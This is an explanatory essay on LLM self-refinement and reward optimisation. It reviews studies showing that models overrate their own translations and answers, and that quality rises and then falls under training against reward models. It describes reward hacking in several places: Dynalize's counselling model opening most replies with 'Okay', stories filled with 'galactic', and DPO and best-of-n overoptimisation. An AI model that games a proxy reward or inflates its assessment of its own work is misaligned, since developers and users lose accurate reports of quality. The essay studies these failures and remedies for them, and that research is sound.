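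$$A=\sum_{i}\sum_{k}|x_i-x_k|,\qquad B=\sum_{i}\sum_{k}|x_i+x_k|.$$

The distance skewness is $1-A/B$. When errors are symmetrical around zero, $A$ equals $B$ and the result is 0. When the model overrates every answer by the same amount, $A$ is zero and the result is 1. For the four answers above, $A$ is 24 and $B$ is 36, which gives one third.

A scorer's bias makes refinement look better than it is only if the bias grows during refinement. Wahi likewise suggests reporting a scorer's initial error separately from any error that optimisation adds.

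### A mistranslation that earned a perfect score

The models translated 100 sentences from each of four languages (Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo) into English. Xu and colleagues chose languages with relatively little text online because GPT-4 already translated major languages such as Chinese almost as well as people, leaving little to refine. Scores range from −25 to 0 (perfect), with one point subtracted for each minor error and five for each major error.

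In one Yoruba sentence, a speaker reports having four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. The table follows GPT-4's attempts.

| Version | Translation | GPT-4's score | Human score | Overrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes" | −11 | −11 | 0 |
| Rewrite 1 | "four healthy rats that have developed diabetes" | −10 | −12 | 2 |
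| Rewrite 2 | "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes" | 0 | −11 | 11 |

GPT-4's first score was accurate. Its rewrites changed some phrases but didn't fix the serious mistakes. The animals are still rats, there are still four of them, and they are still getting diabetes instead of recovering from it. By the second rewrite, GPT-4 found no errors.

The team measured translation quality in all four languages with BLEURT, a program that scores a translation by its similarity to a reference. They converted its scores to the human scale by matching percentiles on about 28,000 translations that people had already rated. GPT-4's and Gemini's ratings of their own translations rose over ten rounds, but the BLEURT scores showed no real gain, so the gap between the two widened.

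A graduate student then compared three models' translations with the references, checking 50 Yoruba sentences per model before refinement and after ten rounds.

| Model | Self-rating | Human score | Bias | Distance skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −6.9 → −0.5 | −15.0 → −15.1 | 8.06 → 14.6 | 0.45 → 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5 | −2.6 → −0.03 | −22.2 → −21.9 | 19.6 → 21.9 | 0.80 → 0.89 |
| Gemini | −8.9 → −0.7 | −17.3 → −18.3 | 9.62 → 17.6 | 0.46 → 0.77 |

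GPT-4's rating of its own work rose by 6.4 points while the human score fell by 0.1, so the whole rise was scoring error. Gemini's average scores imply a starting bias of about 8.4, not the reported 9.62, but the increase is large either way. GPT-3.5's bias grew least only because it started near the maximum, with the model rating its translations as nearly perfect and the student rating them as nearly worthless.

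One annotator is a weak basis for a human check. A strict annotator would lower both human scores without affecting the change between them, but one working from a single reference may mark down good translations that are worded differently. Fifty sentences are also too few to detect small changes reliably. Still, a real six-point improvement would have been hard to miss, and the BLEURT scores didn't show one either.

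### Selection, and errors the judge can't see

The rule for accepting rewrites probably explains much of the growth in bias. Suppose that no rewrite improves a flawed translation, and that the judge overlooks all its errors one time in five, at random. Once a version gets a perfect score, the pipeline keeps it, because no later rewrite can score higher. The original and ten rewrites give the judge eleven chances to make this mistake, so $1-0.8^{11}$, or 91%, of the chains end with a perfect score. An unrelated judge with the same error rate would have the same effect, so growing bias under this rule doesn't prove that a model favours its own work.

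Xu and colleagues also tested selection without any rewriting. Three open models translated each Yoruba sentence up to 32 times and picked the translation they rated highest. These are the biases for the translations they picked.

| Translations to choose from | DeepSeekMoE | Mixtral | LLaMA2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8 | 12.4 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 16.1 | 10.1 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 19.8 |
| 16 | 18.0 | 16.9 | 20.7 |
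| 32 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

When LLaMA2 chose from 32 translations, it overrated its choice by more than twice as much as it overrated a single attempt. This procedure closely resembles how Self-Rewarding makes preference pairs, so the result applies to that method more directly than the refinement results do.

Selection doesn't fully explain the overrating, because GPT-4 overrated its translations by 8 points before any refinement. In another test, GPT-4 and Gemini rated an outside system's translations of 100 Yoruba sentences lower than BLEURT did. The system was Madlad400-10B. The models then paraphrased the translations, with no selection. Quality fell, but the models judged the paraphrases to be improvements.

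Xu and colleagues conclude that models favour text in their own style, but a poor grasp of the source language could produce much the same result. If GPT-4 can't interpret the Yoruba construction for mice that used to be diabetic, it will mistranslate the sentence and then miss the mistake when it rates the translation. It can still judge whether the English reads well, and refinement did make the translations more fluent and easier to understand, according to a separate automatic measure. Giving the judge a fresh conversation, as the essay study suggests, wouldn't help here because it still couldn't interpret the Yoruba.

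### Word lists and mathematics

In the constrained-writing task, models had to fit about 30 given words into a short text, and a program checked whether every word was there. Refinement helped at first. GPT-3.5 used all the words in about 2% of its first attempts and about 20% by the fifth round, while GPT-4 started at around 40%. Both then stopped improving, but their estimates of their success had risen much faster than their actual success. A model can easily name some of the missing words when it has left out fifteen, but may judge the text complete when it has left out only two.

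The program counts only exact matches, which may account for part of the gap. One of GPT-4's texts contains "removing" and "serving" where the list has "remove" and "serve", and most readers would accept those.

Bias also grew on 100 competition mathematics problems, even when the researchers replaced self-criticism with voting. To vote, the model solved each problem ten more times and took the most common answer. Voting removes random errors, but if a model tends to make the same mistake, the wrong answer wins the vote and looks well supported.

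### Larger models and outside feedback

Larger models had less self-bias. On Yoruba, self-bias levelled off after the fifth round in the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA2 but kept growing in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions.

Accurate outside feedback had a stronger effect. InstructScore, a model that compares a translation with the reference, gave each model the location, type and severity of its errors, but no corrections. BLEURT scores then rose steadily for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini, and their bias was lower than with self-feedback, so the models could evidently fix many errors that they couldn't find themselves. In the example about the mice, GPT-4's human score rose from −11 to −2 and then −1.

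However, InstructScore used the reference translation to produce its feedback, and anyone who already has a correct translation has little need for a refined one. The experiment therefore shows what good feedback could achieve, but not how to get it without a reference. GPT-4's last version is also so close to the wording of the reference that the model may have been trained on this public test sentence.

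### What refinement improves in newer models

Later studies repeat parts of this work with newer models, though none combines successive self-ratings with human grades as the essay study did. They suggest that the strongest judge models now show little bias towards their own writing, but models still have trouble finding their own mistakes.

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 hard problems from fields including law, mathematics and the humanities. GPT-4.1 checked each answer against a list of about ten requirements, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. The table gives pass rates before revision and after four chances to revise.

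| Model | First answer | Revised alone | Revised with feedback on failed requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-4o | 8.3 | 6.9 | 70.5 |

The feedback came from the same list used to calculate the pass rate, so large gains in the last column are unsurprising. In a more informative test, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the full list but wasn't told which requirements it had failed, and its pass rate reached 75.8%. As in the translation study, the model could make most of the corrections when told what to look for, although a good list of requirements also contains part of the answer.

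Models working alone could stop at any turn, so stopping was an implicit self-rating that the answer needed no more work. These ratings were far too generous. On average, the models stopped around the third or fourth turn, when even the best one gave passing answers to fewer than a third of the problems.

Refinement does better when the aim is good prose. Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, had models translate literary texts and then revise the translations several times. Professional translators assessed more than a million words in seven language directions. The table shows how their scores changed after refinement with a simple request for a better translation. (The overall score isn't an average of the others.)

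| Model | Overall | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +12.2 | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | +4.4 | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +7.8 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | +5.6 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 |

These are real improvements by human standards, which the 2024 translation study didn't find. The languages were mostly major ones, so the models were far more proficient in them than GPT-4 was in Yoruba. But the accuracy scores of the three strongest models fell slightly, so the refined versions read better without being more faithful to the original.

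Tan and colleagues looked for the reason in the probabilities DeepSeek-V3 assigned to the text. After four rounds of refinement, the text was more probable as writing in the target language but less probable as a translation of the source. The model was also no more likely to change words it had been unsure of than words it had been confident about. It seems to have moved the text closer to its usual style instead of searching for errors. Asking it to list the errors first didn't reliably help, because its lists overlapped little with those of a separate judge.

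### Do newer judges favour their own work?

Recent translation studies have found that one judge clearly favoured its own translations, while some others showed little favouritism. In *DiscoX* (2025), OpenAI's o3 ranked its own translations first, but human experts ranked them third. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no such bias. In *M-GATE* (2026), three small judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google overrated translations from their own exact models by an average of just 0.035 points, and most of the effect came from Google's judge. These judges had an easier task than GPT-4 had with Yoruba, because they only compared an English sentence with the version produced by translating it into another language and back.

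*Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores for its own translations with those of two unrelated judges. Gemini's scores were 0.3 points higher than one judge's and 2.4 points lower than the other's, so it wasn't lenient toward its own work. However, it scored translations by two weaker models 10 to 22 points lower than the other judges did. In a direct comparison, it would therefore favor its own translations by a wider margin than the other judges would. Gemini may be better at spotting poor translations, but we would need human scores to tell.

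Differences between judges can also look like favouritism when they aren't. In *MITRA-Swarm*, Bhardwaj, Seth and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma models translate 1,000 Sanskrit verses in 12 different set-ups. In every set-up, a Gemma judge gave scores 2 to 7 points higher than GPT-4o-mini did. They treat this as self-preference, but Gemma might score all translations generously, and they didn't test it on translations by other model families. Self-refinement raised the average score from GPT-4o-mini by 0.12 points, less than the 0.21 points they count as noise.

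The effect of a shared conversation persists in newer models. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 to fix software problems and rate the fixes, then ran tests to see which ones worked. In a new conversation, a model rated a working fix higher than a failing one about 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when the model rated a fix in the same reply in which it wrote it, and to 92% when it did so in a later turn of the same conversation. Ratings of failing fixes rose most. Merely telling a model that it had written something had little effect, so the bias seems to depend on the conversation itself.

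A fresh conversation doesn't guarantee a good review, though. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. A review in a new session scored 28.6% on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms avoided. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which is not significantly worse, and a second review in that session scored 21.7%. An earlier version of the paper reported a clear advantage for the new session over the single review, but that advantage disappeared after Song excluded a run whose records could not be verified.

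Self-review can also be too harsh. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewing its own answers caught more errors than any other reviewer, but it rejected 35% of the correct answers, and accuracy didn't improve significantly. A reviewer from another model family caught fewer errors but improved accuracy, with 2.3 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 6.6 for self-review. Self-review did little damage only because the model usually repeated its correct answer after a mistaken rejection.

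One possible remedy is to have the judge solve the problem before it looks at the answer. According to *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), this reduced the share of wrong answers that a judge accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. It may help less in self-refinement, where the judge could make the same mistake as the model that wrote the answer and take the matching results as confirmation.

### From wrong ratings to wrong labels

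The 2024 studies revised answers without training any model on them. They show that self-ratings can produce wrong preference labels, but not what a model learns from those labels or whether training on them leads to drift.

The Yoruba example shows what the labels could look like. If GPT-4's scores decide which version is chosen, its three versions make three pairs.

| Chosen over rejected | GPT-4's margin | Human margin | Label |
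|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite 1 over original | 1 | −1 | Backwards |
| Rewrite 2 over original | 11 | 0 | No real difference |
| Rewrite 2 over rewrite 1 | 10 | 1 | Right |

Dropping pairs with small margins would remove the backwards label here, but it would keep a tie scored as an overwhelming win. With InstructScore's feedback, human scores rose at each step, so labels favouring the later version would all have been right.

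A model could also learn a habit from labels that are always wrong in the same way. If GPT-3.5's chains regularly added paragraphs about leadership philosophy and the judge kept approving them, DPO could exaggerate the pattern, as it did with bold headings in Geng and colleagues' experiments.

Labels can also be reliable for one quality but not another. In a blind comparison of DeepSeek-V3's literary translations before and after refinement, Tan and colleagues found that translators who had a preference chose the refined version for fluency 97.5% of the time. For accuracy, they chose it in 37 of 40 cases in Spanish but only 14 of 27 in German. A rule that always marks the refined version as chosen would therefore give good fluency labels in both languages, but its accuracy labels in German would be little better than chance.

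## Training against a reward model until quality falls

A model trained on a scorer's choices can repeat the scorer's mistakes in all its later answers, and each further iteration builds on those mistakes. In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured what happens when this optimisation goes on for a long time.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

Tracking quality with human labels would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy and checked how the gold score changed.

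They optimised in two ways: best-of-$n$, in which the proxy picks one of $n$ answers, and reinforcement learning. They measured how far each method had moved the answers from the starting model's with the KL divergence, and used its square root, $d$. For best-of-$n$, the divergence depends only on $n$:

$$d^2=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Two formulas fitted the average gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

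The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how sharply it later falls.

Suppose $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$ for best-of-$n$ (made-up values). The slope of the curve is $\alpha-2\beta d$, which reaches zero at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)=2.5$. The divergence there is 6.25, which best-of-$n$ reaches with about 1,400 answers per prompt.

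| Answers per prompt | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |

Four answers already give more than half of the maximum gain, and the drop after the peak is gentle. The proxy's score keeps rising throughout the table, so a developer who saw only that score would continue past the peak.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to answers that no longer resemble the proxy's training data. Independent random errors, like those in the best-and-worst-of-four example, can't explain the fall. Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, and more training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point did no better than stopping early.

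The gold model, which serves as the truth in this experiment, also makes mistakes, as a riddle in the paper's appendix shows. Among 10 answers to "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, it picked one about a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher than the sponge and the gold model scored much lower. Among 30,000, the proxy picked one about a pothole, and the gold model scored that above the sponge.

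Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model. If a proxy learns from $M$ comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, the gain in quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among answers and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers. In this simplified model, the comparisons reveal nothing about any other answer, so the best anyone can do is pick the best of the relevant ones among those $2M$. The best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. With $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations, a gain of 37%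 for 500 times the data.

Real reward models generalise to answers they have not seen, but the highest gold score in the experiments still followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely. Plain $\log M$ often fitted almost as well, so the diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula. A developer with more comparisons can optimise only a little further.

### DPO has the same problem

Most refinement pipelines train with DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that quality can still rise and then fall. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. For each method they tried seven values of $\beta$, which here controls how close a model stays to its starting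 point. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

Win rates rose and then fell as models moved further from their starting point. When the settings allowed more of this movement, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, while the largest one trained with IPO hardly deteriorated. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but the win rates are themselves scores, since they come from GPT-4's verdicts.

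Correcting for length changed when the decline began but didn't prevent it. For DPO, neither the training loss nor the share of pairs that the model ordered correctly was closely related to the win rate, so a developer has to test the model's answers during training to know when to stop.

DPO's loss leaves much of the model's behaviour undetermined, as the CLAIR experiments showed. Rafailov and colleagues give a small example with three possible answers and two contradictory labels. One label prefers the first answer to the second, and the other prefers the second to the first. A model minimises the loss if it gives each of these two answers half the probability, but also if it puts almost all its probability on the third answer, which nobody has rated.

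### Dynalize: counselling and story writing

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) give a recent example with much larger models in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, on two tasks. In clinical counselling, the model writes the next reply in a conversation with a client, and the reward model was trained on psychologists' preferences. In creative writing, the model writes a short story, and the reward model was trained on human preferences between stories.

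At each of the 200 training steps, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 prompts, and the training made responses more likely if they scored above the average for their prompt. During training, the team tested the model on MindEval, where a judge rates simulated counselling sessions from 1 to 6, and on EQ-Bench Creative Writing, where a judge scores stories on 22 criteria for a total from 0 to 100.

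When training used the reward model alone, the reward kept rising on both tasks, but MindEval scores peaked early and then declined, and the story scores fell too. The table compares these results with those from Dynalize, the team's remedy. "Late average" is the average over checkpoints between steps 150 and 200.

| Task and method | Best checkpoint | Late average | Step 200 | Late reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
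| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

#### What the reward model favoured

Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Replies also became longer, repeated what the client had just said and ended with a choice of two options. In one conversation, a client said that meeting their wife after her dentist's appointment and eating ice cream together had made them smile. The trained model replied as if this were the story of how the couple met, with a question about what she was like "on that first date" and then an offer to talk about family or something else.

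By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Repetition also spread to the model's private reasoning, which was never part of the reward model's input. The share of reasoning texts that named the Reddit forum the story prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

None of this would be obvious from a single response, as with the stock reassurances that Anthropic's assistants gave in 2022. Baldo and colleagues tried to make repetition visible by having the model write up to four replies in a row to a simulated client, with its earlier replies in view, but MindEval scores still rose and then fell.

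#### Penalties that change during training

Dynalize adds penalties to the reward as new habits appear. Every five steps, a second language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for faults in the ones that scored above average. If it finds the same fault in responses to at least two prompts, it writes a short description, such as "Stacked multi-part questions". A further check discards descriptions that duplicate an existing penalty. A smaller model then checks every new response against the whole list, and the reward becomes

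$$r_t(x,y)=r_{\text{RM}}(x,y)-0.5\times(\text{number of penalties that } y \text{ triggers}).$$

A penalty leaves the list once none of the sampled responses triggers it. The counselling run produced 20 penalties and the story run 15.

The timing matters because the training compares responses to the same prompt. If all 16 begin with "Okay", they all lose half a point, so their ranking stays the same and the model learns nothing from the penalty. The penalty works only while some responses still open differently. Until a penalty explicitly covered them, "Okay" openings in the counselling run spread just as they had without Dynalize.

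Dynalize ended 0.45 points ahead of ordinary training on MindEval and 4.8 points ahead on stories. Part of that lead comes from letting the ordinary model train for too long. A developer could stop at that model's best checkpoint, which scored 3.69 on MindEval and 58.9 on stories. Dynalize's late averages are still 0.15 and 1.9 points higher, so it seems to offer a benefit beyond early stopping, though each method was run only once per task. Dynalize also didn't fully prevent the decline, since its own scores at step 200 were somewhat below their peaks.

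#### How independent are the benchmarks?

Three of the five people behind Dynalize also helped create MindEval. GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the patients and judged the sessions, so its standards for a good reply influenced both the training and the test. About half of Dynalize's lead on MindEval comes from one of the test's five criteria, which rates whether replies sound natural and avoid formulaic language and repeated phrases. The penalties target nearly the same things.

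Baldo and colleagues also had Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judge the same sessions. Dynalize led by 0.46 points with Kimi as the judge and 0.64 with DeepSeek, so its lead doesn't depend on GLM being the judge, although GLM still played the patients. EQ-Bench comes from another developer, but GLM was its only judge here. The team reports no human ratings on either task.

The evidence that quality declines without penalties is stronger than the evidence for the size of Dynalize's gain. GLM had no part in training the model without penalties, and all three judges scored that model's counselling lower at the end than at its peak. People might not agree with the judges, because the reward model learned from psychologists and some of the penalties forbid things that psychologists may reasonably like, such as explaining why a technique works.

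### DICE: a model that labels its own data

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses no outside scorer. After DPO, every answer has an implicit reward, $\beta\log R(y)$, where $R(y)$ is again the answer's probability after training divided by its probability before. Their method, DICE, uses this reward to label new data. The model answers each prompt 16 times, DICE pairs the answers with the highest and lowest implicit rewards, and DPO trains the model on these pairs. In the next iteration, DICE compares the newly trained model with the one before it, so the new labels favour whatever the last iteration made more likely. If that iteration taught the model a bad habit, these labels will tend to reinforce it.

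One reason to try this anyway is that a model may be fairly good at judging the kind of answers it writes. On 500 pairs of the model's own answers, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o's preference 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same data and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 comparisons.

#### Length correction and replay

The implicit reward strongly favoured long answers. In the first batch of pairs, the chosen answer was on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected one. Chen and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for each character, choosing the penalty that brought the average difference closest to zero. With it, the chosen answer was on average 21 characters shorter than the rejected one. The penalty protects against a specific error that they knew about in advance.

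Replay protects against errors that Chen and colleagues couldn't identify. Half of the training pairs came from the dataset used for the model's original DPO training, so the model never trained only on its own labels. These older pairs come from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled, so replay ties the model to GPT-4's preferences, although Chen and colleagues describe the pairs as human preference data.

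The table shows AlpacaEval 2 results for Zephyr-7B after one iteration. It started at 12.7% with length correction and 10.7% without.

| Older pairs | Length penalty | Length-corrected win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 13.3 | 15.4 | 2,570 |
| None | Balanced | 18.9 | 19.3 | 2,109 |
| None | Double | 14.4 | 9.1 | 876 |
| Half | None | 15.9 | 19.1 | 2,600 |
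| Half | Balanced | 19.0 | 17.7 | 1,848 |
| Half | Double | 14.9 | 10.8 | 1,185 |

Without the balanced penalty or replay, the model gained almost five points in raw win rate but less than one after correction for length. The penalty accounts for nearly all of the length-corrected improvement, and adding replay to it made almost no difference in the first iteration. Over two iterations, an even mix of old and new pairs gave the best result.

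Continuing to train Zephyr on only the old preference pairs was no safer. Its corrected win rate rose to 13.4%, then fell to about 5% in the second iteration. The same training did not harm Llama-3-8B.

With both safeguards, two iterations raised the length-corrected win rate to 20.7% for Zephyr and from 18.2% to 27.6% for Llama-3-8B. Llama's raw win rate doubled from 15.5% to 31.0%, overtaking its corrected rate. Its answers had probably become longer, even though the two responses in each training pair were about equally long on average, so balancing length in the training data doesn't guarantee that a model's answers won't grow. Chen and colleagues found that performance did not keep improving beyond three iterations. They also chose one of the training settings by its AlpacaEval results, which makes the reported gains somewhat optimistic.

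### When the preferences change

Choosing a reward model that does well on held-out comparisons may not avoid these problems, because those comparisons usually come from the same dataset as the training data, with similar prompts and the same labelling rules. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on other datasets that are supposed to measure the same thing. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness.

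In one set of experiments, a small model learned from one dataset's labels and then labeled further pairs for a larger model. The larger model often beat its small teacher on the dataset they had both learned from, but not reliably on other datasets. For example, one training method greatly improved a Qwen model's performance on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, but the same model was slightly less accurate than its teacher on Anthropic's harmlessness data.

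Fine-tuning may be replacing general features that the larger model learned in pretraining with ones that suit a single dataset. To limit this, Le and colleagues penalised changes in the model's internal representation of each answer. In one case this raised the improvement on an unseen dataset from 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points, but the penalty didn't always work. A Qwen model trained this way on HelpSteer3 beat its teacher by 4.7 points on UltraFeedback but scored 2.6 points below it on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

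All these reward models learned from another model's labels, so the results may overstate the problem for those trained on human labels. Some of the failures may also reflect differences in what each dataset's labellers wanted, rather than mistakes. Anthropic's workers, for example, preferred different replies after the company told them to stop rewarding evasive ones. Developers still face much the same problem, because the reward model doesn't measure what people now want.

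### Refined answers and fresh labels

Refined answers can differ from a reward model's training data even if nobody's preferences have changed. As with Anthropic's revisions, that data contains few answers as good as those a refiner aims for, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of these methods, gives this as a reason for retraining reward models on new outputs. Rewrites can also have unusual features because the refiner is given a draft and an instruction to improve it. One of SGPO's rewrites began by repeating the user's instruction, which few first attempts would do. If the training data contains hardly any such answers, the reward model's scores for them are unreliable because they are based on features that mattered in other kinds of answers.

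Gao and colleagues worked out what retraining on fresh labels could achieve. Suppose that training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same throughout and the distances add up, the gold score becomes

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

This is $k$ times the gain from a single stage of length $d/k$. In effect, the model repeats the early rise in quality $k$ times and never reaches the decline, so four stages would give four times the maximum gain of one.

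Actual gains in quality are smaller than reward-model scores suggest. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four iterations of labelling, reward-model training and reinforcement learning. They used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters, a language model with 410 million and proxy reward models with 70 million. In the first iteration, the gold score eventually fell below zero. By the fourth, the best method had largely closed the gap between the proxy and gold scores, but most methods improved little after the third.

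The best method pooled the comparisons from all iterations and restarted from the original model each time. Using only the latest comparisons was less effective. Averaging several reward models was no better than using the newest one, although averaging helped more when the reward models were larger.

Wolf and colleagues got poor results when they started each iteration from the previous iteration's model. Gao and colleagues' formula describes this set-up but assumes that each stage builds on the last one's gains. Wolf and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps, long enough to push the model past its peak, and a better reward model could not reverse the decline. In the third and fourth iterations, the model's average gold score never rose above zero. A developer who wants to continue from the latest model should therefore stop each iteration early. SynPO restarts from the initial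 model every time, as did the best method in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, while DICE continues from the latest one.

Baldo and colleagues also retrained their counselling reward model, with less success. They added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000 or so, each pairing a reply that had none of the known faults with one that had at least one. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on test comparisons (78.6% against 78.5%), and training against it led to the same rise and fall on MindEval.

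They report that the new reward model encouraged mostly different faults, such as extreme brevity, as in ending a conversation with just "Night." But several old faults came back under similar names, including stacked questions, repeating the client's words and explaining the clinical rationale. The added pairs evidently did not remove some of the biases they were meant to correct.

The source of the labels may explain why retraining worked better for Wolf and colleagues. Their new comparisons came from the gold model, so each iteration added new information about quality, including about faults nobody had listed. Baldo and colleagues labelled their new pairs without psychologists. The preferred reply had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model, and a language model flagged which replies had faults. Any error in the old reward model that wasn't on the list of faults could therefore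 carry over to the new one.

EVOLVE lacked blind human comparisons of drafts and rewrites. Such comparisons would also show whether a refinement pipeline needs a new reward model. If the current one agrees with people about as often on rewrites as on ordinary answers, retraining can wait. Wolf and colleagues needed only 1,000 new comparisons per iteration, but a program produced their labels with perfect consistency, and human labels are noisier.
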